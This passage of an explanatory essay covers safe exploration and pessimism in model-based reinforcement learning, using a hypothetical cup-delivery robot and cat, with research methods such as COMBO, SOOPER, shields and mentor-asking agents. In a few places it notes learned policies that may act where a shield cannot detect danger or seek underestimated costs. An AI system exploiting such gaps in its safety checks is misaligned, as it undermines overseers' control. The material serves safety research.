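MOPO's own measure, the largest predicted standard deviation, has a similar weakness. *COMBO* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared it with the true model error in two simulated tasks that required behavior absent from the recordings, and it predicted the error poorly in both. This is evidence against only that measure, which isn't based on disagreement, and it comes from a paper that proposes a replacement.

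Their replacement, COMBO, needs no estimate of uncertainty. It trains a function that predicts the total future reward of each action, then lowers these values for situations and actions in imagined rollouts and raises them for those in the recordings. A pass beside the cat that is possible only in the model loses value even if every model in an ensemble would predict that it works. In a task where a robot arm had to learn to close a door from recordings of policies trained to open it, COMBO succeeded 98.3% of the time, MOPO 65.8% and MOReL 42.9%.

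Disagreement is still worth measuring, particularly in models that track only a few positions and speeds, where it has worked well. In Kidambi and colleagues' simulated tasks, a policy's pessimistic score was never much higher than its real score. For a robot that sees through cameras, the developers should first check that disagreement rises in the cases where their own tests found errors. If disagreement stays low near the dummy cat, no value of $\lambda$ will make the planner cautious enough there without making it too cautious everywhere else.

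### What pessimism costs

A pessimistic planner rejects good plans along with bad ones. Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on recordings of a simulated hopping robot, half of them from an expert, and reported a score of 23.7 on a scale where an expert gets 100. The same learning method without the penalty scored 56.0, and simple imitation of the recordings scored 111.9. MOReL, which is also pessimistic, later scored 108.7 on that task, so the loss came more from how MOPO applied its penalty than from pessimism itself.

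Kidambi and colleagues prove how the loss depends on coverage. With plenty of data and a good planner, the policy falls short of the best possible one by at most about

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E\big[\gamma^{T}\big],$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $T$ is the number of steps before the best policy first does something unknown. For $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is 181 out of a possible 200 if the best policy leaves familiar ground after ten steps, but only 1.3 if it does so after 500. A robot whose best route passes something unfamiliar right outside the kitchen may therefore learn almost nothing useful.

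Improving the recordings helps more here than improving the penalty. MOReL's simulated four-legged walker scored 3,663 with recordings from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with an equally large dataset of random actions.

In a home unlike any in the recordings, every route may count as unknown. The penalties are then all large, and the ranking of plans means little. A pessimistic agent needs a fallback for this case, such as asking a mentor. It also won't correct its world model on its own, because it avoids the places where it would collect the missing data.

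Pessimism protects against unfamiliar outcomes, but familiar outcomes can also be harmful. For example, the cup robot is very familiar with standing still in a dark hallway, so $u$ is close to zero, but someone can still trip over the robot.

### Shorter rollouts, and knowing where to stop

Developers can also limit the damage from an uncorrected error by shortening rollouts, which leaves out the late steps, where errors have usually grown most. The formula for the safe horizon supports this approach. But *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) warns that short horizons can lead to shortsighted decisions, as in the example of the cat that gets out through the open front door.

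A learning algorithm that cuts rollouts short must also estimate the value of the state where it stops, and it may never have trained on what follows from that state. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives evidence that this matters. When the true dynamics replaced the learned model, which removed all prediction errors and penalties, existing methods based on uncertainty penalties failed completely in most environments. Some failures that look like model error therefore come from how the algorithm learns from rollouts, and correcting the model won't fix them.

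Frauenknecht and colleagues vary the length of each rollout according to its uncertainty. A rollout ends when a single step is too uncertain, or when the total uncertainty of its steps passes a second limit, which catches small errors that add up. With limits of 1 per step and 5 in total, a rollout over open floor at 0.1 per step could run for 50 steps. Near the cat's basket, at 0.8 per step, it would end after six, and a first step at 1.2 would end it immediately.

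With this approach, a small one-wheeled robot learned to race from 11 minutes of real driving and clearly beat a conventional controller that plans with a hand-built model. The group also used the same kind of model to train a filter that replaces dangerous actions. In their tests, the filter had about a hundredth as many failures as methods that only limit the expected number of failures, though it has no rigorous guarantee.

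These results assume that uncertainty is a good stand-in for error, and they come from models of positions and speeds. The paper lists camera-based models as an open problem and cites *Biased Dreams*. The cup robot's developers could already use variable rollouts for the robot's own motion. Before using them for the cat, they would still have to show in the test room that rollouts stop where the predictions go wrong.

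### When a repair spoils something else

A neural network uses the same parameters to make predictions about cats and cups, so training it on one can change its predictions about the other. When this makes the other predictions much worse, researchers call it *catastrophic forgetting*. RENEW's experiments show an example in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where the original model had an average error of 0.0377. After training with 100,000 labels on pairs from random states, the error rose to 0.0428, although every label was correct. With pairs from uncertain states, it fell to 0.0257.

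Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest that random pairs often come from situations the model already predicts well, and that training on its inaccurate imagined steps in those situations overwrites good predictions. Their method also retrains without the original recordings, which a company may not always have. The cup robot's developers have their recordings, so they should include a good share of the old deliveries in the training data for every repair.

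A repair can raise a model's average accuracy while making it forget some of what it had learned. Before the repair, the model might be right in 960 of 1,000 test scenes with cups and 60 of 100 with cats, which is 92.7% overall. Afterward it is right in 950 and 90, or 94.5%. The model has improved on cats, but at least ten scenes with cups have gone from right to wrong, and if those are the ones with hot tea near a child, the robot has become more dangerous. The developers should therefore run both versions on the same scenes and look at every case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

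Prediction scores alone won't show whether the repair made the robot safer. In a simulated navigation task in *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), an ensemble predicted ten steps ahead more accurately than a model of another design, yet agents using the ensemble collided in 36% to 40% of episodes, compared with 16% to 18%. After each repair, the developers also need to repeat these tests:

- **The failed test, with new scenes.** A model retrained on 50 passes by a dummy cat may have learned those 50 passes. The new scenes should change the floor, the light and the cat's position.
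- **The search for overrated plans.** Once the fast route past the cat has a realistic score, the planner will prefer the next most overrated plan, which no earlier test may have examined.
- **Calibration for the plans the planner now selects,** since these are no longer the same plans.
- **The uncertainty limits.** Disagreement usually shrinks with more training, so a threshold set for the old ensemble may let dangerous plans through in the new one.
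- **The runs without harm.** If the earlier version completed 30,000 clean runs, the new one has completed none. Replaying the old situations shows where the two versions choose the same action, and the developers can concentrate new runs where they differ.

Wang and colleagues treat feedback and updates as a separate stage in a world model's life, because an update can introduce new errors or leave old ones in place. These tests should therefore be repeated for every later update, including small ones that concern only the crockery.

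A test also becomes less reliable as developers try more repairs against it. Suppose they try ten repairs that don't work, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, and they would release that one. Developers should set aside some scenes that nobody uses to choose or adjust a repair, run only the final candidate on them, and replace the scenes if that candidate fails.

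## Limiting what the agent may try

Suppose the repaired cup robot passes its tests and moves into a home. It still has to learn things specific to that home, such as how far it slides on the waxed hall floor and how the cat reacts to its wheels. It can learn them only by taking actions whose results it can't yet predict well, so the developers need a rule for deciding, before each action, whether the robot may try it.

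### A budget for harm

Most research on this problem starts from the *constrained Markov decision process*. The agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the expected safety cost within a budget $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d .$$

The budget limits only the average harm per delivery. If injuring the cat counts as 1 point and the budget is 0.01 points per delivery, a policy that injures the cat on one delivery in a hundred is acceptable. At 20 deliveries a day, that means 73 injuries a year. An optimizer also tends to use up the budget. If passing close to the cat saves time, the best policy within the budget will pass close just often enough to reach an average of 0.01.

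Discounting can make a delayed harm count for almost nothing. Suppose the robot opens the front door and a car kills the cat three minutes later. At ten steps a second, that is 1,800 steps, and with $\gamma=0.997$ the death counts for $0.997^{1800}\approx0.0045$. A policy that kills the cat this way on every delivery would stay within the budget of 0.01. Developers can add up harm without discounting, as As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025) do in *ActSafe*, but they must also keep counting until the cat has had time to reach the road.

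The budget may also apply only to the finished policy. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, point out that the budget has to be large enough to let the agent explore but small enough to make the final policy safe, and that the usual approach accepts some violations during training. An agent in a real home has to stay within the limit from its first delivery.

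A stricter approach limits every state instead of the average. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, require the agent to stay within its limits at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. The cup robot, for example, could be required to stay at least 10 cm from the cat. Under this rule, many good deliveries can't make up for a bad one, but with $\delta=1\%$ for each robot, up to ten robots in a thousand could still be expected to break the limit at some point.

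### Allowing only what is safe in the bad case

To enforce such a limit, the robot needs to know how wrong its prediction could be. Let $\mu$ be the predicted clearance between the wheel and the cat, $\sigma$ the standard deviation that expresses the model's uncertainty, and $m$ the required clearance. The robot may make a move only if

$$\mu-3\sigma\ge m .$$

Suppose the model predicts a clearance of 0.30 m and the developers require 0.10 m. If $\sigma$ is 0.05 m, the lower bound is $0.30-0.15=0.15$ m, so the robot may make the move. If the prediction is less certain and $\sigma$ is 0.08 m, the lower bound is $0.30-0.24=0.06$ m, so the robot must choose something else.

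The decision changes at a $\sigma$ of about 0.067 m. At that value, if the model's errors follow a normal distribution, the real clearance will be below 0.10 m on 0.13% of passes, or about ten of the 7,300 the robot makes in a year. If the errors can have any distribution with that standard deviation, the best guarantee is that this happens on at most 10% of passes.

The rule also fails if the model underestimates its uncertainty. Suppose its estimate is 0.05 m when the true figure is 0.10 m. The robot will make the move, and if errors are normally distributed, it will come too close about 2.3% of the time, or 166 times a year. Singh's test of a walking robot's world model showed that such underestimation is a realistic problem.

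### How the safe region grows

A robot that follows this rule can gradually do more, because harmless experience reduces the model's uncertainty about similar actions. Suppose $\sigma$ is 2 cm at a clearance the robot has already tried and grows by 0.4 cm for every centimeter closer to the cat. If the robot has passed at 50 cm, it may try 35 cm next, then 26, 22 and 19. The steps get smaller, and the clearance never goes below 16 cm, because even a familiar pass needs the required 10 cm plus three times 2 cm.

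ActSafe applies the same idea to whole policies. It adds a new policy $\pi$ to its safe set if the set already contains some policy $\pi'$ for which

$$P(\pi')+D(\pi,\pi')\le d .$$

$P(\pi')$ is the highest expected safety cost of $\pi'$ under any model that still fits the data, and $D(\pi,\pi')$ is a bound on how much the costs of the two policies can differ. Suppose the budget is 0.10, the slow route has a pessimistic cost of 0.07, and a slightly faster version could add 0.05. The total of 0.12 exceeds the budget, but if further slow deliveries lower the pessimistic cost to 0.04, the total falls to 0.09 and the robot may try the faster version. The agent chooses the policies in its safe set with the most uncertain predictions, since data from these do most to enlarge the set.

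As and colleagues tested this in simulation. On two simple balancing tasks, ActSafe never behaved unsafely while it learned, but a version without pessimism did. On tasks with camera images, ActSafe broke the safety limits much less often than earlier methods, but only after a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which nothing penalized unsafe behavior. At ten steps a second, the cup robot would have to spend about five and a half hours in a test room to complete this warm-up.

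All of these methods need an initial set of safe behavior. If the set is empty, the robot can't start. If it contains a dangerous policy by mistake, the robot may carry out that policy immediately and then use it as grounds for judging other policies safe. The robot also can't reach safe behavior if it would have to go through unsafe behavior first. For example, a cat might ignore a very slow robot and avoid a fast one but panic at medium speed. A robot that speeds up gradually would never get past medium speed. Prajapat and colleagues accept this limitation because the robot could find the faster behavior only by risking an unsafe one.

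The other requirement is honest uncertainty. The research papers replace the number 3 with a factor $\beta_n$ and consider every possible rule $f$ for the next state in the set

$$\mathcal F_n=\big\{f:\ |f(s,a)-\mu_n(s,a)|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a)\ \text{for all } s,a\big\},$$

where $\mu_n$ and $\sigma_n$ are the model's prediction and uncertainty after $n$ updates. If the true rule belongs to this set, a policy that is safe for every member of the set is safe in reality. But to calculate $\beta_n$, the developers need to know in advance how irregular the true rule can be. Engineers can estimate this for a wheel on a waxed floor. A sleeping cat may ignore a robot at 22 cm and leap up at 19, and no number of calm passes at greater distances would reveal this.

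### SOOPER

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present SOOPER, an algorithm that starts from a cautious policy the developers already have. For the cup robot, this could be a slow route behind the table, learned in a simulator. SOOPER then repeats four steps:

1. The robot begins an episode with an exploratory policy. Before each action, it estimates the total safety cost of the episode if it takes this action and then follows the cautious policy.
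2. If the estimate is below the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy chooses the action.
3. After the episode, the software retrains the world model on all the data collected so far.
4. The software trains a new exploratory policy on rollouts from the updated model.

The condition in the second step is

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t)<d .$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the safety cost so far in this episode, and $Q$ is the predicted safety cost from now on, including a penalty of $\lambda\sigma$ for uncertainty at every predicted step. Ignoring discounting, suppose the budget is 10 points and the robot has already used 2 by bumping a chair. A shortcut would probably add 3, plus an uncertainty penalty of 4. The total is 9, so the robot takes the shortcut. Beside the cat, the penalty rises to 6 and the total to 11, so the cautious policy takes over. The robot can therefore try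 things the cautious policy never would, as long as it expects it can return to cautious behavior within the budget.

In the fourth step, the exploratory policy can try dangerous actions because the rollouts are imaginary. A rollout ends where the cautious policy would take over on the real robot. The exploratory policy receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would still earn, so it learns to avoid the takeover wherever it can safely earn more. It also gets a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain. When the researchers removed the early endings, the agent kept relying on the cautious policy and had higher safety costs.

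Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected safety cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that the average reward per episode approaches that of the best safe policy. The proof assumes calibrated uncertainty, smooth dynamics and a cautious policy that, from every state, has no higher expected safety cost than the best safe policy. The last assumption is hard to meet, because the explorer may hand over control to the cautious policy in a state where staying safe is already difficult.

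In five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those the cautious policy had learned in, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training. It earned at least as much reward as the other methods that stayed within the budget. It also worked with camera images in a task where a cart has to swing up a pole.

The researchers then trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. The car chose actions 60 times a second, and the cautious policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, the average cost stayed within the budget, and the car ended up with roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy. In another experiment, the cautious policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER again improved on it within the budget.

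This is good evidence that an agent can explore on real hardware without exceeding an average limit, but it doesn't show that the car never hit a tire. The cost of a collision depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump had a low cost. In simulation, each reported cost was usually an average over 128 runs, so individual runs could have exceeded the budget. The practical version also takes its uncertainty from an ensemble of models, which can all make the same wrong prediction. Because training rewards the explorer for avoiding takeovers, it could learn to seek situations where the estimated cost is too low. The developers should therefore compare estimated and measured costs in the episodes where no takeover happened.

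### Exploring without resets

SOOPER assumes that the environment is reset before each episode. This is possible with a toy car, which an operator can put back at its starting point, but not with a frightened cat, whose mood the operator can't reset. *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* (Prajapat et al., NeurIPS 2025) presents a method for learning in one continuous run, without resets.

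At every moment, the agent must have a plan that stays within the limits and ends in a known safe region, whichever model in $\mathcal F_n$ is correct. For the cup robot, this region could be a corner of the kitchen where it can wait. Among such plans, the agent picks one that at least one model predicts will lead to a poorly understood situation. The robot either gets there and collects data about that situation, or ends up somewhere else, which shows where that model is wrong. In both cases, it can then make a new plan without first returning to the kitchen corner.

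With high probability, the agent stays safe throughout and, in finite time, learns the dynamics well enough to act almost as well as possible within the region it can safely reach. The proof assumes that random disturbances have a known maximum size. In simulations of a drone and a racing car, the agent accumulated about a tenth as much tracking error as two alternatives, one that never learned and one that explored before starting the task. The method's structure suits a home, but a living room is far more complex to model than a drone with six state variables.

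### Starting from demonstrations

Another way to limit exploration is to start from human demonstrations. In *MoDem-V2*, Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues (2023) tested an existing method on a real robot arm. The method had learned from demonstrations, but its planner considered the whole range of possible actions from the start. The arm immediately exceeded its torque limits and couldn't learn the task, even though the researchers had set fixed limits on speed, acceleration and torque. Tighter limits could have left the arm too weak for the task. Penalizing high torque didn't solve the problem in simulation either, because the agent learns from a penalty only after it has pushed too hard.

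MoDem-V2 starts by copying the demonstrations and gradually lets the planner choose more of the actions, until it chooses all of them after a fixed number of steps. The planner considers only actions similar to those its learned policies suggest, and it gives lower scores to plans whose value is uncertain. With these changes, the arm learned to push objects, pick up a juice container and turn an object in its hand. In simulation it had far fewer safety violations than the original method.

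But the handover follows a fixed schedule, so the planner gains control even if the model hasn't improved. The cup robot's developers should make each increase in the planner's control depend on test results. They would also need a stricter definition of harm. On the real arm, a violation was a hardware fault that required a person to intervene. In simulation, violations also included contact forces above 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10 kg object, though a much smaller force could injure a cat's tail.

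*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem: an agent that stays close to the demonstrations never learns to correct its mistakes. Its method, RECON, trains a cautious main policy and a separate explorer. The explorer gets a bonus for uncertain situations, multiplied by a score for how well the main policy could return from there to expert-like behavior. The score is computed by running the main policy in the world model for five steps. The explorer controls 150 of the 500 steps in a training episode, and only the main policy is kept after training.

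In a simulated maze, success rose to 100%, from 41% with a similar method that had no explorer. On a handle-pressing task, success was slightly lower with RECON, at 70% instead of 75%. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

RECON uses "recoverable" in a narrow sense. If the cup robot ran over the cat's tail and was back on its normal route half a second later, RECON would count that as recoverable. It has no penalty for unsafe outcomes, and it assesses recovery using the same world model that exploration is supposed to improve. The cup robot could use RECON to choose informative actions, but only from those that a separate safety rule already allows.

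### Shields and fallback policies

A *shield* is a check between the policy and the motors that replaces actions it classifies as unsafe. Its rules can be simple. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a real robot that learns within fixed geometric limits, without a second robot or a person to supervise it. Such limits can keep an arm away from the edge of a table even if the world model is wrong, but they can't protect a cat that walks into the permitted area.

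A shield that uses a world model can cover more dangers but may share the model's errors. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) studied a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast as usual in a slippery zone. One existing shield treated disagreement within an ensemble of models as a warning. The models kept agreeing, so the shield didn't respond before the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the difference between the state the model predicted and the state it infers from the next camera image. They draw a region around the next prediction, making the region larger when recent errors have been large, and search it for the most dangerous state. If even the safest behavior could lead to failure from there, a safety policy takes over. In the slippery zone, the error rose at once and the car turned away from the obstacle in time.

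They also tested the method on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. When the camera images arrived late, their shield rescued many runs that would otherwise have failed, and the best alternative rescued half as many. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the settings used on the arm, the error in a 20-second run could exceed the size of the region on up to about 51% of steps, and even that limit holds with only 75% probability. The researchers acknowledge that the method offers no formal guarantee of safety. It also becomes more cautious only after a prediction fails, which is too late if the first failure is the cat leaping under a wheel.

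Whenever a shield is triggered, the robot needs something safe to do. For the cup robot, that is probably stopping, which takes time. At 1 meter per second, with a 0.3-second delay before it brakes at 2 meters per second squared, the robot travels 55 cm before it stops. At 0.3 meters per second, it travels 11 cm. Slowing down near the cat therefore gives the shield more time and makes contact less harmful.

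A fallback can also cause harm itself, as the Cruise robotaxi did when it pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. The right fallback depends on the situation:

| Situation | Fallback | How it could do harm | A better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cup of hot tea, child ahead | Brake as hard as possible | The tea spills on the child | Slow down early and keep the cup level |
| Something under a wheel | Stay where it is | The robot's weight remains on the cat's tail | Cut the drive and sound an alarm, with a wheel that a person can lift by hand |
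| Lost position in a dark hallway | Wait for help | Someone trips over the robot | Stop with a light and a sound |
| Cat blocks the only route | Back away | The robot hits a person behind it | Stop, then reverse only if the sensors show free space |

Developers should test the fallback in the situations where the robot will use it, including tight corners and half-finished turns. A shield can also intervene too often. In a simulated task with a robot arm and a vase, the shield based on disagreement had the fewest failures after the researchers disturbed the model, but it intervened so often that the arm frequently got stuck. Cao and Bansal rightly consider an unfinished task less serious than a broken vase. In a home, though, a shield that keeps stopping the robot may leave it stuck on the stairs, and the owner may switch the shield off.

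### Guardrails and proofs

Some proposals put the safety check inside the planner. Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes an agent that minimizes a predicted cost. Its designers fix part of that cost so that learning can't change it. LeCun later called such fixed terms *guardrail objectives*. A cup robot with a guardrail against touching animals would reject any plan in which it predicted touching one, even if its owner asked it to hurry.

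This guardrail is a sensible protection against bad instructions and against an agent that learns to care less about safety. However, it checks predicted outcomes, so a plan passes if the model wrongly predicts no contact. The method of Latyshev and colleagues has the same problem, because it follows a plan only if learned estimates rate it at least as rewarding and at least as safe as a safe policy. *SafeDojo* (2026) has it too, because it learns its safety signals from imagined rollouts to avoid dangerous trials. SafeDojo did well in physical tests, but good average results don't show what happens where the imagined rollouts are wrong.

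The slippery car shows how such a check can fail. One shield that Cao and Bansal tested compared two estimates of future safety, both computed with the same faulty model. As the car entered the slippery zone, the warning score stayed at zero for several steps because the two estimates did not yet indicate any trouble.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a more rigorous approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Other people can check the proof without trusting the verifier. For the cup robot, the specification might require the chance of crushing an animal to stay below one in a million per delivery.

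The main objection is that the proof holds only as far as the model does. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of harm in the model is at most $\varepsilon$, and at each step the model misstates the probability of any set of next states by at most $\delta$. Over $H$ steps, the real chance of harm is then at most

$$\varepsilon+H\delta .$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, $\delta$ is one in 10,000 and the delivery has 100 steps, the guarantee is only that the chance of violating the specification in the real world is at most about 1%. Almost all of that 1% comes from model error, so a stronger proof would barely lower it. The specification can also be wrong, for example if it covers crushed animals but not a cat that stops eating because it is afraid of the robot.

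Supporters have good replies to parts of this objection. The model can include its own uncertainty, so that the proof covers many possible worlds instead of one. This works if the real world is among them, which confidence-bound methods also require. Developers can also compare predictions with observations while the robot runs and withdraw the guarantee when they disagree, although the first disagreement may be the accident that the guarantee was supposed to rule out.

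The most convincing reply is that some useful proofs need only a simple model. A 10 kg robot with a verified speed limit of 0.3 meters per second never has more than 0.45 joules of kinetic energy on a level floor, whatever the cat does. At 1 meter per second it would have 5 joules. Engineers can test the few assumptions behind this proof, such as the robot's mass and the reliability of its speed sensor. The proof doesn't cover a wheel stopping on the cat's tail or hot tea spilling, which each need their own limit. The cup robot's developers should therefore aim for proofs about speed, force and braking rather than rely on one that depends on a learned prediction of the cat.

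### Releasing the robot in stages

None of these methods removes the risk that an assumption is wrong, so the developers should also limit how much harm a wrong assumption could do. They can start with few robots, low speeds and harmless loads, and relax one limit at a time. If they changed the speed and the home together, they couldn't tell which had caused a new problem.

| Stage | What the robot may do | What must happen before the next stage |
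|---|---|---|
| Test room | Explore with plastic cups and a dummy cat | The shield and every fallback work in staged emergencies |
| One home, with the cat elsewhere | Carry cold water at 0.3 meters per second | Sliding and braking stay within the predicted ranges on every floor |
| The same home, with the cat present | Follow the cautious policy and stay at least 50 cm from the cat, with an operator at a stop button | The cat's movements stay within the predicted ranges, and the owner sees no signs of distress |
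| The same home, with limited exploration | Try slightly closer or faster passes, one change at a time | Near misses don't become more common |
| Ten different homes | Use only the behavior that earlier stages approved | The results hold in each home, not only on average |

Each stage also needs a maximum number of trials. If tests with the dummy show that the risk of contact is at most one in 10,000 per pass, and the developers accept a 1% chance of any contact during the next stage, they can allow 100 passes. Tests with a dummy can't confirm that the same limit holds for a live cat, so the first live passes should be slower and farther away than the tests suggest is necessary.

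Small stages won't reveal the rarest harms. Ten robots that each pass a cat 20 times a day make 6,000 passes in 30 days, far fewer than the 300,000 needed to rule out a one-in-100,000 chance of killing the cat on each pass. So even if there have been no accidents, the developers should wait longer before adding more robots. They should also start each new version of the model at an early stage, on a few robots, while the others keep the old version.

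### Signs that should stop exploration

Before each stage, the developers should write down which events will end exploration. If they decide afterward, they may be tempted to explain away a bad result. When exploration ends, the robot should return to its approved behavior, or to a fallback if that behavior is also in doubt, rather than freeze where it is.

Outcomes outside the predicted ranges are the most direct warning. If the model gives a range that should contain the closest distance to the cat on 99% of passes, about two of 200 passes should fall outside it. Eight would be unlikely to happen by chance, since a calibrated model would have eight or more only about 0.1% of the time if passes are independent. The developers should count whole passes, because consecutive steps within a pass share errors. They should also keep separate counts for cats, people and furniture, as in the tests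 before release.

Some events should stop exploration the first time they happen:

- The robot touches a person or an animal when the model predicted no contact.
- A fallback fails, starts late or makes the situation worse.
- Something happens to which the model gave almost no probability, even if nobody is hurt.
- A sensor that the shield depends on fails or disagrees with another sensor.
- The home changes in a way that no test covered, such as the arrival of a baby or a second cat.

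Other signs are gradual. The shield may intervene more often each week, or braking distances may increase as the wheels wear down. Prediction errors may grow while the models in the ensemble continue to agree, which means the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are no longer a safe basis for exploration. Fewer interventions can also be a warning if near misses don't decrease too, because the policy may have learned to act where the shield fails to detect danger.

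The program that applies these rules should run separately from the learning agent, and the agent should be unable to change the thresholds or restart exploration. If one robot touches a cat unexpectedly, the developers should stop exploration on every robot with the same model, since the others will probably make the same mistake. The developers should resume exploration only after they have found the first wrong step in the chain from prediction to action, fixed it and repeated the tests that the fix could affect.

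## Asking a person for help in unfamiliar situations

When the cup robot stops exploring, it also stops learning, unless someone who already knows about a danger can show it what to do. Researchers call this helper a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that the agent can ask to act or advise. For example, the robot's owner may know that the cat bolts when anything approaches from behind, so the robot can learn this without frightening the cat again. Cohen and colleagues compare this with how parents let a child risk a broken arm but protect the child from a broken neck until the child can judge danger alone.

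If the robot asked before every action, the mentor would save no effort over carrying the cups themselves, so the robot needs a rule for when to ask.

### Mentee asks when it expects to learn a lot

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent which must become optimal everywhere eventually tries everything. In the same paper, they designed Mentee, an agent with a more modest aim. Mentee never explores on its own. At each step, either Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs, or a mentor chooses the action.

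Mentee has beliefs about how the environment works and about which policy the mentor follows. *Information gain* measures how much new evidence changes these beliefs. For example, settling a question with two equally likely answers gains one bit. Suppose the robot has no idea how likely a close pass is to touch the cat, so it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Its expected gain from watching one pass is about 0.28 bits. The expected gain from the next pass falls to about 0.05 bits after ten passes without contact, and to about 0.006 after a hundred.

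The chance that Mentee asks at a given step is

$$p_{\text{ask}}=\sum_{m\ge1}\ \sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}V_{m,k}\Big\}.$$

Here $V_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from $m$ steps under the mentor's control. The constant $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee asks. The fractions in front add up to 1, so $p_{\text{ask}}$ is a weighted average over short and long periods of mentoring. With $\eta=0.1$, the term for a single step is 0.2 if the expected gain is 2 bits, and reaches its maximum of 1 at 10 bits. The longer periods matter because some lessons take many steps, such as how the cat reacts to a whole crossing of the room. Looking back $k$ steps means Mentee is likely to keep asking until such a lesson ends.

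Cohen and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, the chance of asking goes to zero and

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\big(V^{\text{Mentee}}-V^{\text{mentor}}\big)\ge 0 ,$$

where $V$ is again the value of a policy, the weighted average of its future reward. In the long run, then, Mentee does at least as well as its mentor would from the same situation, and it may do better. The proof requires that Mentee's initial beliefs give some weight to the real environment and to the mentor's real policy, and that its uncertainty is finite. If that uncertainty amounts to 50 bits, Mentee can't expect to gain a whole bit from its mentor more than 50 times, so eventually it has almost no reason to ask. By then it also predicts the results of the mentor's policy correctly, and would switch to that policy if its own were worse.

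The theorem compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over in Mentee's *current* situation, so even a wrecked robot can meet the standard. Mentee also isn't safe between requests for help, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that poor generalization could lead it to destruction while it pursues reward. For example, the cup robot could be wrongly certain that the cat will move, expect to learn nothing by asking, and keep driving.

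Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee asked the mentor for help on about 6.7% of steps. On average, it earned more than the mentor and more than three agents designed to become optimal in any environment, which explored until they fell into traps. The experiment supports the claim that a cautious but aimless mentor can be enough. It was an easy case, though, because Mentee knew from the start that squares could hold traps, whereas the cup robot's model was learned without any examples of cats.

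### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, added the missing protection between requests. Their agent ranks its world models by how probable it considers them, takes the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fraction $\beta$, and chooses the policy whose value is highest in the worst of these models:

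$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V^\pi_\nu .$$

The set $\mathcal M^\beta$ contains the models the agent has taken, and $\beta$ sets how pessimistic the agent is. Suppose the cup robot has three models of the cat.

| World model | Probability | Value of passing the cat | Value of going around |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat moves away | 90% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| The cat stays put | 8% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
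| The cat jumps at the wheels | 2% | 0 | 0.6 |

At $\beta=0.8$ the robot considers only the top model and passes the cat. At $\beta=0.95$ it also considers the model in which the cat stays put. This lowers the worst-case value of passing to 0.2, so the robot goes around. At $\beta=0.99$ it considers all three models and still goes around.

To decide whether to ask for help, the agent randomly draws one world model and one guess about the mentor's policy, weighted by its beliefs. It computes the value the mentor would achieve in that world, and asks if this value exceeds its own best worst-case value plus a random positive amount. Suppose someone has blocked the way around the table, so that the robot's best worst-case value is 0.2, while the drawn value for the mentor is 0.7. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the robot asks with a probability of 25%. Otherwise, it follows its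 own plan with the best worst-case value. It is certain to ask only if that worst-case value is zero.

#### Events that have never happened before

This agent has the same two guarantees as Mentee, and Cohen and Hutter also proved a safety theorem for it. An *event* is any set of situations and actions that a program could identify from the agent's history, such as "the robot drives a wheel over an animal". The theorem states that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause a given event unless the event has already happened while the mentor was in control. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

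The proof uses a hypothetical model of the world that matches reality until the event $E$ happens, after which every reward is zero. Until $E$ happens, no observation can distinguish this model from reality, so the agent can't rule it out. If $\beta$ is high enough, the model stays in the set that the agent considers. Any plan that begins by causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, asks the mentor.

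The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)} ,$$

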